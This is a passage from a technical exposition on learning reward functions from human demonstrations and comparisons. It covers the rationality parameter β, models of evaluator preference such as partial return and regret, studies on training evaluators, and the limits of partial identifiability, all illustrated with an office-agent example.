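| What the owner does | Options the owner had | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two mornings | The two mornings | The morning itself |
| Demonstrates a morning | Every feasible morning | The morning itself |
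| Switches the agent off | Switching it off or leaving it on | The work so far and then nothing, or the full planned run |
| Praises or scolds the agent | Praise or scolding | What the agent did, or what the owner had expected |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the owner might have given | All the runs that comply with it, equally weighted |

The meaning of an instruction depends partly on which other instructions the person could have given. An agent that does nothing all day complies with "don't email clients without asking". But the owner could have told the agent to do no work and didn't, so they probably want work done.

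If A, B and C are the only feasible mornings and score 1, 1 and 2, the owner demonstrates C with probability e² / (e² + 2e) ≈ 0.58 when β is 1. That is lower than the 0.73 for picking C over B, because there are now three options instead of two.

Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying the probability of each. In the earlier example with three equally likely penalties, the owner picked B over A. Suppose the owner also demonstrates C on another day.

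| Penalty | Probability of picking B over A | Probability of demonstrating C | Product | Updated probability of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 23% |
| 2 points | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 37% |
| 3 points | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 40% |

The comparison alone gave the highest penalty a probability of 49 per cent. The demonstration lowers that probability, because an owner who strongly objected to unapproved actions would have been less likely to produce C.

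Multiplying assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward function. If the owner misunderstands what "unapproved" covers, both answers contain the same mistake and the calculation counts it twice. Jeon and colleagues also pointed out that people choose which kind of feedback to give. An owner who switches the agent off instead of correcting it probably thought that a correction would not be enough.

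The learning system knows which options the person had in a comparison but has to guess them in a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues warned that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences. Suppose the owner doesn't know that C is possible and demonstrates A because it is better than B. A system that assumes optimal behaviour and includes C among the options would take the owner to have chosen A over C, and wrongly conclude that saving minutes has no positive value. For A still to be at least as good as B, it would also have to wrongly conclude that an unapproved action is harmless or even desirable.

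### Setting β for each kind of feedback

Jeon and colleagues' formula allows a different β for each piece of evidence. With comparisons alone, fixing β at 1 just sets the scale of the reward. With two kinds of feedback, only one β can be fixed this way, and the ratio between the two determines how much each kind counts. An owner who is clumsy with the agent's controls but good at judging its work should have a lower β for demonstrations than for comparisons.

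Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that researchers usually set β to 1 or used another fixed value for every kind of feedback. They tested whether this matters, mostly with simulated people moving around small grids. To estimate β, they gave each person a known reward function to pursue and chose the β that made the resulting feedback most likely. When feedback was very noisy, using this estimate led to much better reward inferences than assuming β was 1, and worked about as well as knowing the true β.

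Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose the owner's true penalty is one point, which makes C the best morning, but the owner demonstrates B by mistake. The learning system initially gives the true penalty a probability of 33 per cent. After the mistake, this falls to 29 per cent if the system assumes that β is 0.2, 12 per cent if it assumes 1, and less than one in 10,000 if it assumes 5. With a high β, the system treats the mistake as a deliberate choice and would need many good demonstrations to recover. Too low a β mainly slows learning, although it can also lead the system to ask for the wrong kind of feedback.

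Fitting β helped with some non-random errors. It improved inferences about simulated people who were short-sighted or who paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not about those who were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, the results were often much worse than with a correct model of the bias.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the controls slippery, so demonstrating was hard. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped particularly when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request.

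The study was small, and its calibration method is hard to use outside the laboratory. People can easily pretend that red squares are worth three points when a researcher asks them to, but the owner of an office agent would find it harder to adopt a stranger's attitude to unapproved emails. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledged the problem and noted that one could instead estimate β and the unknown reward together.

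### People who are still learning the task

A fixed β also assumes that the person does not improve. An owner who has just started using the agent's tools may need several weeks to learn which mornings work out best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. The learner sees the reward of each action they take, but the observer sees only the actions. The results are mathematical, with no experiments on people, and depend on how the learner learns.

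In the first model, the learner has "no regret". Regret is the total reward the learner has lost compared with the best policy in hindsight, and "no regret" means that this total grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero. The model does not specify how the learner achieves this. An observer can then find good actions by predicting that the learner's last action is best. In a task with a single repeated decision and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the learner's by at most one.

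But no method can guarantee recovering the rest of the reward function from such a learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner who always takes the same action. The learner has no regret if that action is the only one worth anything, or if all actions are equally good. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, so whatever reward function it predicts must be wrong in at least one, however long it watches. Likewise, an owner who demonstrates C every morning doesn't show whether A would have been nearly as good or a disaster.

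The second model is a Boltzmann learner, who chooses according to the formula with β but scores the options by a current estimate of their rewards. The estimate approaches the truth over time. This learner continues to take worse actions occasionally, and takes bad ones less often than mediocre ones, so the frequencies are informative:

reward of an action = (1/β) × log(share of the time the learner takes it) + a constant

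If β is 1 and the owner produces A on 21 mornings out of 100, B on 21 and C on 58, then C scores about one point more than A or B. The early mornings distort these shares, but less so as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's accumulated error grows like the square root of the number of steps, T, the observer's grows only slightly faster, like √(T log T). The average error therefore shrinks towards zero. They prove a similar result for tasks with many states, but it gives less weight to states the learner seldom visits.

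These guarantees require the observer to know β, and they weaken for actions the learner rarely takes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer can also learn to match a Boltzmann learner's eventual policy efficiently. They also note that the model doesn't capture people's limited ability to reason, because the learner must eventually estimate every reward correctly.

The two models imply, oddly, that a person who makes the right kind of mistakes reveals more about their rewards than one who makes none. Comparisons can supply the missing information without the mistakes, because an evaluator can choose between two behaviours even if they would never do either.

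### When to use demonstrations and when to use comparisons

Jeon and colleagues compared demonstrations with pairwise comparisons in simulated grid worlds where people answered without error. Demonstrations were best at first, when the system knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate. Using both gave more accurate results than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone.

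Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on β. Demonstrations were more informative when people were reliable, but comparisons were more informative when people made many errors, even if β was the same for both. A person who demonstrates badly can produce any of a huge number of trajectories, many of which reveal little about the reward. A comparison can offer only two trajectories, chosen to distinguish between the likely reward functions.

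The office agent shows the same reversal. Suppose the agent can skip approval up to twice in a morning, saving 25 minutes the first time and another 15 the second. The value of a minute and the three possible penalties are the same as before. An owner who makes no mistakes skips approval twice if the penalty is one point, once if it is two, and never if it is three. One demonstration therefore identifies the penalty, while one pairwise choice has only two possible answers, so it cannot distinguish all three penalties.

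| β for both kinds of feedback | Information from one demonstration | Information from the best pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 1 | 0.21 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 0.71 bits | 0.65 bits |
| No errors | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits |

In practice, β is rarely the same for demonstrations and comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues expected comparing to be easier than demonstrating in many settings, which favours comparisons further. Their calculations also ignored effort. A person needs a whole morning to demonstrate a morning's work but may need only a minute to compare two summaries.

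Demonstrations are therefore most useful at the start, for tasks the owner can do well with the controls available. Comparisons are better for refining the reward, and for behaviour the owner cannot produce or would never choose. A careful owner will not demonstrate an unapproved payment, but can say whether it would be worse than missing a deadline.

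## What people score when they compare two behaviours

The weights worked out so far for the office agent are based on the assumption that an evaluator compares segments by partial return, the sum of the rewards in each segment. People may also consider where a segment started, where it left the agent, and whether the agent was lucky. If the fitting procedure leaves out something people consider, it will infer values they don't hold.

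### Four scores for the same segment

Suppose a robot is five steps from a goal and loses one point for every step until it gets there. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that an evaluator picks each half the time, but most people would surely pick the clip where the robot moves towards the goal.

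Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret as the score instead:

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V*(s) is the return from behaving as well as possible from state s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a first and then behaving as well as possible. The regret of an action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), so the best action in any state has zero regret. In the example, the robot can earn −5 at best. After two steps towards the goal it can still finish with −5, so that clip has a regret of 0. After two steps away it has lost two points and is seven steps from the goal, so it can finish with −9 at best, a regret of 4. The regret model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with lower regret counting as better, and predicts that the evaluator picks the first clip with probability σ(4 − 0), or 98 per cent.

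A closely related score is the change in expected return:

change in expected return = partial return + V*(last state) − V*(first state)

For the two clips, the change in expected return is 0 and −4. It equals regret with the sign reversed whenever each action has only one possible result. When chance is involved, the two scores can differ, because regret measures the quality of the decision and the change in expected return also includes luck. Suppose the office agent can send a file without checking the address. This saves ten minutes, worth one point, but one time in ten the file goes to the wrong client, which loses 50 points. On average, the shortcut leaves the agent four points worse off than checking. If the agent takes it and nothing goes wrong, the change in expected return is +1, but the regret is still 4.

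Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed a fourth score, the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(last state)

V has no asterisk here because it is the evaluator's own, possibly wrong, estimate of what will follow. The formula leaves out the value of the first state, so an evaluator who scores this way gives an agent credit for starting in a good position.

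The table gives the probability of picking the first behaviour in each pair if β is 1 and the evaluator's estimates are correct.

| Score | Two steps towards the goal or two steps away, both from five steps away | Two steps towards the goal from ten steps away, or two steps away from it from three steps away | Checking the address or a lucky shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 50% | 50% | 27% |
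| Regret | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Change in expected return | 98% | 98% | 27% |
| Bootstrapped return | 98% | 5% | 27% |

All four models make the same predictions when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no luck. Mornings A, B and C would therefore give the same weights under any of the models if they started from the same mailbox and nothing the agent did had consequences after lunch. The choice of model matters for shorter clips, different starting points and unfinished work.

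### An experiment with a delivery van

To find out which score people use, an experimenter has to know their reward function, which is normally unknown. Knox and colleagues therefore taught a reward function to participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants watched a van move around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move cost one dollar on ordinary road and two on brick. A coin earned a dollar, and a roadblock cost an extra dollar. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either ended the run.

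The participants first drove the van on practice maps, each of which taught one or two of the rules. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers and removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or ever preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers had designed the task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route. That made it a fairly hard test for the regret model, which assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour.

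Since the reward was known, each model had only a scale factor left to fit, which serves as β. On choices held out from the fit, the average loss was 0.69 for treating every choice as a coin toss, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Giving every recorded choice a probability of about 54 per cent would produce a loss of 0.62, and about 57 per cent would produce 0.57. Regret therefore predicted choices better than partial return, but both were rather weak predictors. Some of the loss comes from "same" answers, on which no model can score below 0.69.

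The researchers also looked at pairs that all had the same difference in partial return. People still tended to pick the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This suggests that they weren't judging by partial return alone.

Predicting choices is a means to getting good behaviour, so Knox and colleagues next used each model to fit a reward to the choices, without access to the true reward, and computed the best driving policy for the fitted reward. They split the data into training sets of different sizes. With about 180 choices or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, though the regret model's was nearly always slightly better. With roughly 20 to 90 choices, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. The difference was statistically significant at every size they tested except the smallest.

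These results probably overstate how well the partial return model performs. The researchers collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help that model, and without this batch it produced driving that was worse than moving at random.

The experiment shows that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip, but it is limited as evidence about human values. Participants were applying a scoring rule, in dollars, that they had just been taught, and they may judge differently when the values are their own. Every move had a predictable result, so the data cannot distinguish regret from the change in expected return. Someone who only checked whether the van had got closer to its destination would also have made many of the same choices as someone who worked out the regret.

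The small grid also made regret easy to compute. Regret depends on the best possible behaviour, which changes with every adjustment to the reward weights, so in principle the fitting procedure has to solve the task again each time. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a set of policies in advance and treating the best of them as optimal. It would be much harder to prepare such a set for everything an office agent might do.

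### What the evaluator expects to happen next

Regret and the change in expected return both assume that the evaluator knows how well the agent could do from any position. Marklund and Van Roy doubt this, since one reason to build AI systems is to make good decisions where people can't. They describe a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In one clip, the robot reaches the left edge in a single step. In the other, it takes two steps and gets visibly closer to the treasure. Two evaluators with the same goal can disagree about which clip is better. One who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the second clip, while one who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the first.

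Suppose the grid does not wrap around, and a learning system has an accurate model of it. If the system interprets the second evaluator's choices as regret, it will infer that this person finds the left edge rewarding for its own sake. Under the bootstrapped return model, the system estimates V along with the reward, so the evaluator's false belief can show up as a high V at the left edge and leave the estimated reward correct.

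Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated evaluators on a 5-by-5 grid, who had the same goal but different beliefs about whether the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips, a lot for 25 squares, to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place, because the evaluator's estimate of the future was then the same for both and cancelled out. An owner comparing the office agent's mornings could likewise choose pairs that leave the mailbox and calendar in the same state. The simulated evaluators were programmed to follow the bootstrapped return model, so the experiment is not evidence that people follow it.

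A more recent method makes a different assumption about the future. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, train an agent directly on comparisons of segments, without fitting a reward function. They assume that people score a segment of L steps as

discounted rewards of the first L − 1 steps + γᴸ⁻¹ × Q̂(last state, last action)

where Q̂ is the evaluator's estimate of how much return the agent will earn from its last action onwards if it continues to behave as it does now. The estimate may be wrong by up to a fixed amount. Assmus and colleagues reject regret because an evaluator may not know what optimal behaviour looks like, and argue that it is easier to imagine the agent on the screen carrying on in the same way.

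The two assumptions can lead to different choices. Suppose the office agent ends a segment halfway through a negotiation with a supplier. The position may be excellent for a skilled negotiator, so V* is high. But an owner who has watched this agent mishandle negotiations all week would expect this one to go badly, so Q̂ would be low.

Under this model, the evaluator's guess matters less as segments get longer, because it is discounted more heavily. With γ at 0.99, the guess has 96 per cent of its full weight after a five-step segment and 61 per cent after a 50-step one. But a person can compare fewer long segments than short ones in the same time. Assmus and colleagues derive a bound on the error that includes both effects, and in a simulated running task the best segment length rose with the amount of behaviour the evaluator could watch. A program again stood in for the evaluator, and in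 the robot tasks it used the rewards the agent actually earned in the rest of the run instead of a guess. The experiments therefore show how well the method works if people choose as it assumes, but they don't test whether people choose that way.

### Reading regret as reward

Most developers still assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, asked what happens if they do this while people are in fact choosing by regret. The fitting procedure looks for a number for each step such that the totals explain the choices. If the choices follow regret, the numbers it finds are not rewards but

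A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. In the robot example, the procedure would give 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, although the true reward is −1 for both.

This mistake does surprisingly little harm to the agent's behaviour. An agent that maximises the exact advantage behaves just as well as one that maximises the true reward. It also learns more quickly, because the advantage of each step already accounts for later consequences. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why the partial return model has worked so well in practice despite describing people poorly.

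The fitted numbers are never exact, though, and one kind of error can be serious. Suppose the procedure adds 1.5 to the score for every step. Both two-step clips gain three points, so the predicted choices stay the same and no one can detect the error from the data. But a step towards the goal now scores 1.5 and a step away scores -0.5. A robot can therefore gain a point every two steps by pacing back and forth indefinitely, whereas it would stop gaining points if it reached the goal. With a large enough error in the other direction, a robot would score highest by ending any task as soon as possible, even in failure.

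Knox and colleagues looked for this in 1,080 runs on small simulated grids. They compared agents that added up the fitted numbers as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step, a choice that adding a constant cannot change. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether going in circles earned points and whether the agent ought to finish the task. Including segments that continue past the end of a task, with a reward of zero for every later step, reduces the problem but does not remove it. The second batch of comparisons in the delivery experiment had a similar purpose. One van in each pair finished early, so adding a constant to every step no longer affected both segments equally.

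The mistake matters more to someone who wants to know what a person values. Suppose the owner of the office agent counts an unapproved action as a loss of two points, and the 15 minutes it takes to get approval as a loss of 1.5. Asking first is better by only half a point, so an unapproved action has a regret of 0.5. A developer who reads that figure as a reward will conclude that the owner hardly minds unapproved actions. If the owner later starts answering requests instantly, skipping approval will be two points worse than asking, and the fitted figure will be too small by a factor of four. An advantage describes an action relative to the alternatives available when the evaluator made the choices, so it can't be carried over to a situation with different alternatives.

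Knox and colleagues suggest that the scores from the reward models used to train chat assistants can also be read as advantages. Developers train the assistant to maximise the score of each response, without regard to later turns. This is odd if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, because an advantage already includes the response's effect on later turns. The code is the same in both cases, so the success of these assistants doesn't show which interpretation is right.

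### Changing how evaluators answer

Developers could try to get people to follow the model instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in a paper last revised in April 2026, tried this in three ways, mostly with the same delivery van. Each time, they first taught participants the reward function, left it unchanged, and compared the group with a control group.

The simplest approach was to display a figure next to each segment. One group saw the segment's partial return and another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". Nobody told either group to use the figures. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate these figures would already know the reward function.

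In another experiment, the researchers trained people to calculate one of the scores and choose by it. The training included a worked example, practice pairs with feedback, and warnings about how not to choose. For the final question, the researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" but asked people trained on partial return which path had the highest "score so far".

The simplest approach was to change only the question. The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret. They repeated this in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. Regret and the change in expected return differ in that version, and to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return, the researchers asked which path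 they would prefer to start with.

The table shows how many of the choices each model would predict correctly if people followed it without error.

| What the researchers changed | Model they encouraged | Control group | Group they influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figures | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the figures | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
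| Trained people | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reworded the question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Reworded the question, random tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

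Showing people the figures and training them both had large effects in the original game. Rewording the question had a clear effect only for partial return. In the game with tunnels, neither new question made people follow the intended model significantly more closely, and the one meant to make them choose by the change in expected return significantly shifted their choices towards regret instead.

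Training is most useful if it carries over to new tasks, because developers cannot train evaluators on a task whose reward they don't yet know. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by training people on the delivery van task and then having them judge a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue was a reason. People trained in regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained in partial return, and rated their own ability to work out the score lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Training in regret also had less room to improve people's choices, because the control group's choices already agreed with regret 73 per cent of the time.

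Regret predicted the control group's choices better than partial return did in all four experiments without tunnels. This supports the 2022 result, though the experiments used the same kind of game and again taught participants a reward.

The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only nine or ten, and the significance tests counted individual choices rather than people. The researchers excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the main training experiment, they excluded nine of the 19 people in the control group but only one of the 11 who learned about regret, so some of the difference between those groups could come from who remained in them.

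### Better measurement or just a better fit

The question "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous. One person may judge the agent's decisions, another the outcome and a third the agent's prospects at the end of the path. A fitting procedure that treats all their answers as the same kind of evidence will misread some of them. A more specific question could therefore improve the measurement without changing anyone's values, which is how Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see their interventions.

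They could check this because they knew the true reward. In most of the experiments, the influenced choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's did. This held even for people whose training in regret had not carried over to the spaceship game, so something other than closer agreement with the model may have helped.

In the original game, by contrast, people trained in partial return made choices that fitted the model far better than the control group's, but the rewards learned from those choices produced worse driving. The researchers attribute the worse driving to the undetected constant, because this time they had generated the segments at random and few ended early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached the destination early improved the results.

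Outside the laboratory there is no known reward to check against, so closer agreement with the model is much weaker evidence. People told to pick the path with the higher score can do so even when they don't think it is better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. The average answer was 6.3 out of 7 among those trained in regret and 4.2 among those trained in partial return, so the second group often chose a path they did not think was better. If the owner of an office agent answered like this, the data would look unusually clean but provide little information about the owner's values.

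Training evaluators to follow the preference model also weakens one of the few available checks on it. Normally, if a model predicts held-out choices badly, the developer learns that people are judging by something else. After the training, the model will predict evaluators' choices well even if it describes their ordinary judgement badly. A developer who trains evaluators would therefore need to collect some choices from untrained people, or ask the owner directly whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable.

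It is less risky to use these methods to ask more than one question about the same behaviour. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' example of a lottery ticket, judging by outcomes shows that winning is better than losing, while judging by decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. The owner of the office agent could likewise say which morning turned out better and which one the agent handled better. The lucky shortcut of not checking the address would win on the first question and lose on the second. The first answer would show that the owner likes saving ten minutes, and the second that saving them is not worth the risk of sending a client's file to someone else.

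## What unlimited comparisons can and cannot determine

Even if the preference model described the office agent's owner perfectly and the owner answered unlimited comparisons, some facts about the owner's values would remain unknown, because different reward functions can predict the same choices. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data from the assumed source would determine it, and partially identifiable if the data would determine it only up to a known set of changes. Some of those changes don't affect how the agent should behave, but others reverse what it should do.

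### The size of the weights

The earlier fit gave weights of 0.1 points per minute and −2 per unapproved action, with β fixed at 1. Weights of 0.2 and −4 with β at 0.5 predict the same choices, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the product of β and the difference in score. C beats B by one point under the original weights and by two under the doubled ones, and the owner picks C 73 per cent of the time either way. The exchange rate is 20 minutes per unapproved action in both cases, but a difference in points can't be interpreted without knowing β.

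Comparisons therefore can't show whether one owner cares more than another. If a second owner's choices fit weights of 0.2 and −4 with β set to 1, that owner may care twice as much about minutes and approvals as the first, or may care equally and choose more reliably.

An agent that only maximises its return behaves the same whatever the scale of the reward. The scale matters when developers combine the reward with something else. In language model training, for example, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving τ, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

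### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proposed a general test for whether such gaps matter. They treat a data source as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns the unlimited data that it would produce. Reward functions that produce the same data form a group, and no fitting method can use the data to choose between members of a group. The intended use of the reward is another function, g, such as one that returns the best policies. The ambiguity is harmless if all members of a group give the same result when put to that use:

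f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Suppose that A, B and C are the only mornings the agent can produce. If a minute is worth 0.1 points, the error-free picks in the first example put the penalty for an unapproved action between two and three points, so penalties of 2.2 and 2.9 are in the same group. The agent can still pick the best of the three mornings, because C is best under both penalties. But suppose it later has to choose between B, which scores 1, and a new morning, D, which saves 38 minutes with one unapproved action. D scores 1.6 if the penalty is 2.2 and 0.9 if it is 2.9, so the better choice depends on the exact penalty, which the picks don't determine.

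The test gives only a yes or a no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead calculate the largest loss each available decision could cause under any reward function that fits the data, and recommend the decision for which this loss is smallest. The owner could lose up to 0.2 points if the agent chooses D (when the true penalty is three) and up to 0.8 if it chooses B (when the true penalty is two), so the agent should choose D. If even the smallest worst-case loss is too large, the developer has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

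### What each kind of comparison leaves unknown

Skalse and colleagues worked out the groups for several kinds of comparison. They assume that people judge by return, that the fitting procedure knows β and the discount factor γ, and that the evaluator sees every pair as often as necessary. They let the reward for a step depend on the next state, s′, as well as on s and a. In the table, "noisy" choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and "noiseless" ones always go to the higher return. A lottery is a set of possible trajectories with a probability for each.

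| What the evaluator compares | Choices | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | Noisy | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Full trajectories from a starting state | Noisy | Potential shaping, with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach |
| Segments of any length | Noiseless | The rewards of impossible steps and at least the scale (R′ = cR with c > 0). In some environments, everything except the order of the step rewards and which of them are zero |
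| Full trajectories from a starting state | Noiseless | At least the scale, potential shaping as above, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
| Lotteries over full trajectories | Noiseless | Exactly the scale, potential shaping as above, and the rewards of unreachable steps |

The proof for noisy comparisons of segments is short. One segment in a pair can be empty, with a return of zero. If the evaluator picks a single step over the empty segment with probability P, the reward for that step is

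R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log [P / (1 − P)]

If β is 1 and an owner picks an unapproved action over nothing 12 per cent of the time, the action's inferred reward is about −2. But the question is a strange one to ask, because an owner comparing an unapproved email with nothing at all may imagine that the email stays unsent, which could be good or bad in itself.

The statistician can compare every full trajectory with one reference trajectory. These comparisons determine each trajectory's return relative to the reference, but not the reference's own return or how a trajectory's return is divided among its steps.

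### Potential shaping

Potential shaping moves reward between steps without changing which full runs are better. It starts from a potential Φ, a number for each state, which must be zero at the end of a task. The new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds a state's potential to the return when the agent enters the state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Over a segment of n steps, the intermediate terms cancel, so the partial return changes by γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). In a full trajectory, only −Φ(first state) remains, which is the same for every trajectory from the same start.

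Suppose the office agent can draft a contract and then send or delete it, or it can send a standard letter instead. There is no discounting, and the potential is two points when a draft is ready and zero otherwise.

| Behaviour | Reward if only sent documents count | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the contract | 0 | 2 |
| Send the draft | 3 | 1 |
| Delete the draft | 0 | −2 |
| Full run: draft, then send | 3 | 3 |
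| Full run: draft, then delete | 0 | 0 |
| Full run: send the standard letter | 2 | 2 |

A comparison that stops at the draft can reveal whether the owner values a draft for its own sake, which no comparison of full runs can do. With β at 1, the owner picks drafting over doing nothing half the time under the original reward and 88 per cent of the time under the shaped one.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it never changes which policies are best. Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that the optimal advantage is the true reward shaped with V* as the potential. For the robot five steps from its goal, this shaping gives the same figures as before, −1 + (−4) − (−5) = 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 + (−6) − (−5) = −2 for a step away.

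If the aim is only to find the best policy in one fixed environment, most of the ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues found that noisy comparisons of segments or full trajectories are enough for this, as are demonstrations under the usual models. Their results also imply that unlimited noisy comparisons of full trajectories contain all the information in unlimited noisy demonstrations from the same environment. Demonstrations are still useful alongside comparisons when data are limited, as they are in practice, or when the demonstrations come from a different environment.

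### Why mistakes are informative

Noiseless comparisons leave more unknown than noisy ones, so mistakes can be as useful here as they were in demonstrations. An owner who never errs always picks B over A, whether the penalty for an unapproved action is 2.2 points or 2.9. An owner who follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β at 1 picks B 55 per cent of the time if the penalty is 2.2 and 71 per cent if it is 2.9. These percentages give cardinal information because they show how much better B is, while error-free choices give only the ordinal information that B is better.

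Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. If the owner presses the wrong button in one comparison out of ten, however large the difference between the options, B wins 90 per cent of the time under either penalty. The penalty's size then cannot be inferred from the errors, even with more data. Whether real errors have the form needed to infer it is an empirical question.

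Noiseless choices can still determine exchange rates when the options are varied enough. An owner who could compare mornings with every possible number of minutes saved would start to prefer the unapproved action at the exact number of minutes that justifies it. Skalse and colleagues' proof includes a similar case, with two actions that earn 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice is worth as much as taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio between them, so only the scale remains unknown. But in an environment that ends after a single rewarded step, any positive number for that step predicts the same choices.

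### A gamble that a ranking cannot settle

An agent that takes risks needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that a noiseless ranking of outcomes may not be enough. Their agent can take a safe action worth 0 points or a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and wins the other half. Winning ranks first and losing ranks last whether a win is worth 11 points or 9, but the agent should take the gamble at 11, where it gains half a point on average, and refuse it at 9, where it loses half a point on average.

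| Value of a win | Noiseless ranking of outcomes | Average value of the gamble | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Win, safe, loss | +0.5 | Risky |
| 9 | Win, safe, loss | −0.5 | Safe |

Noisy choices distinguish the two cases in principle. With β at 1, the evaluator mistakenly picks the safe outcome over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,000. With β at 0.1, the evaluator picks the win 75 per cent of the time if it is worth 11 and 71 per cent if it is worth 9, a difference that a few thousand answers would reveal if β were known. The amount of data needed in practice therefore depends heavily on β.

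Asking about the gamble before anyone knows the outcome is simpler, and makes the_question a comparison of lotteries. An evaluator who chooses by expected return takes the gamble if a win is worth 11 and refuses it if a win is worth 9. The exact value of a win can be found by varying the odds until the evaluator is indifferent between the gamble and the safe action, which happens at a 48 per cent chance of winning if a win is worth 11, or 53 per cent if it is worth 9. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such choices determine a person's utilities up to their scale and an added constant, and the last row of Skalse and colleagues' results is the same theorem applied to rewards. The theorem requires people to weigh gambles by expected value, which they often don't do.

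### Runs of different lengths

Comparisons can also fail to determine the right behaviour when every action has a predictable result, as a counterexample from Knox and colleagues shows. To adapt it to the office agent, suppose the agent can get a decision from the owner by making one phone call or sending two emails. The agent loses 10 points for a call. For each email it loses either 4 points, which makes two emails better than a call, or 6, which makes them worse. An evaluator who compares only single steps, and does so without error, will prefer an email to a call in both cases. The data would therefore be the same, although the agent should send the emails in the first case and call in the second.

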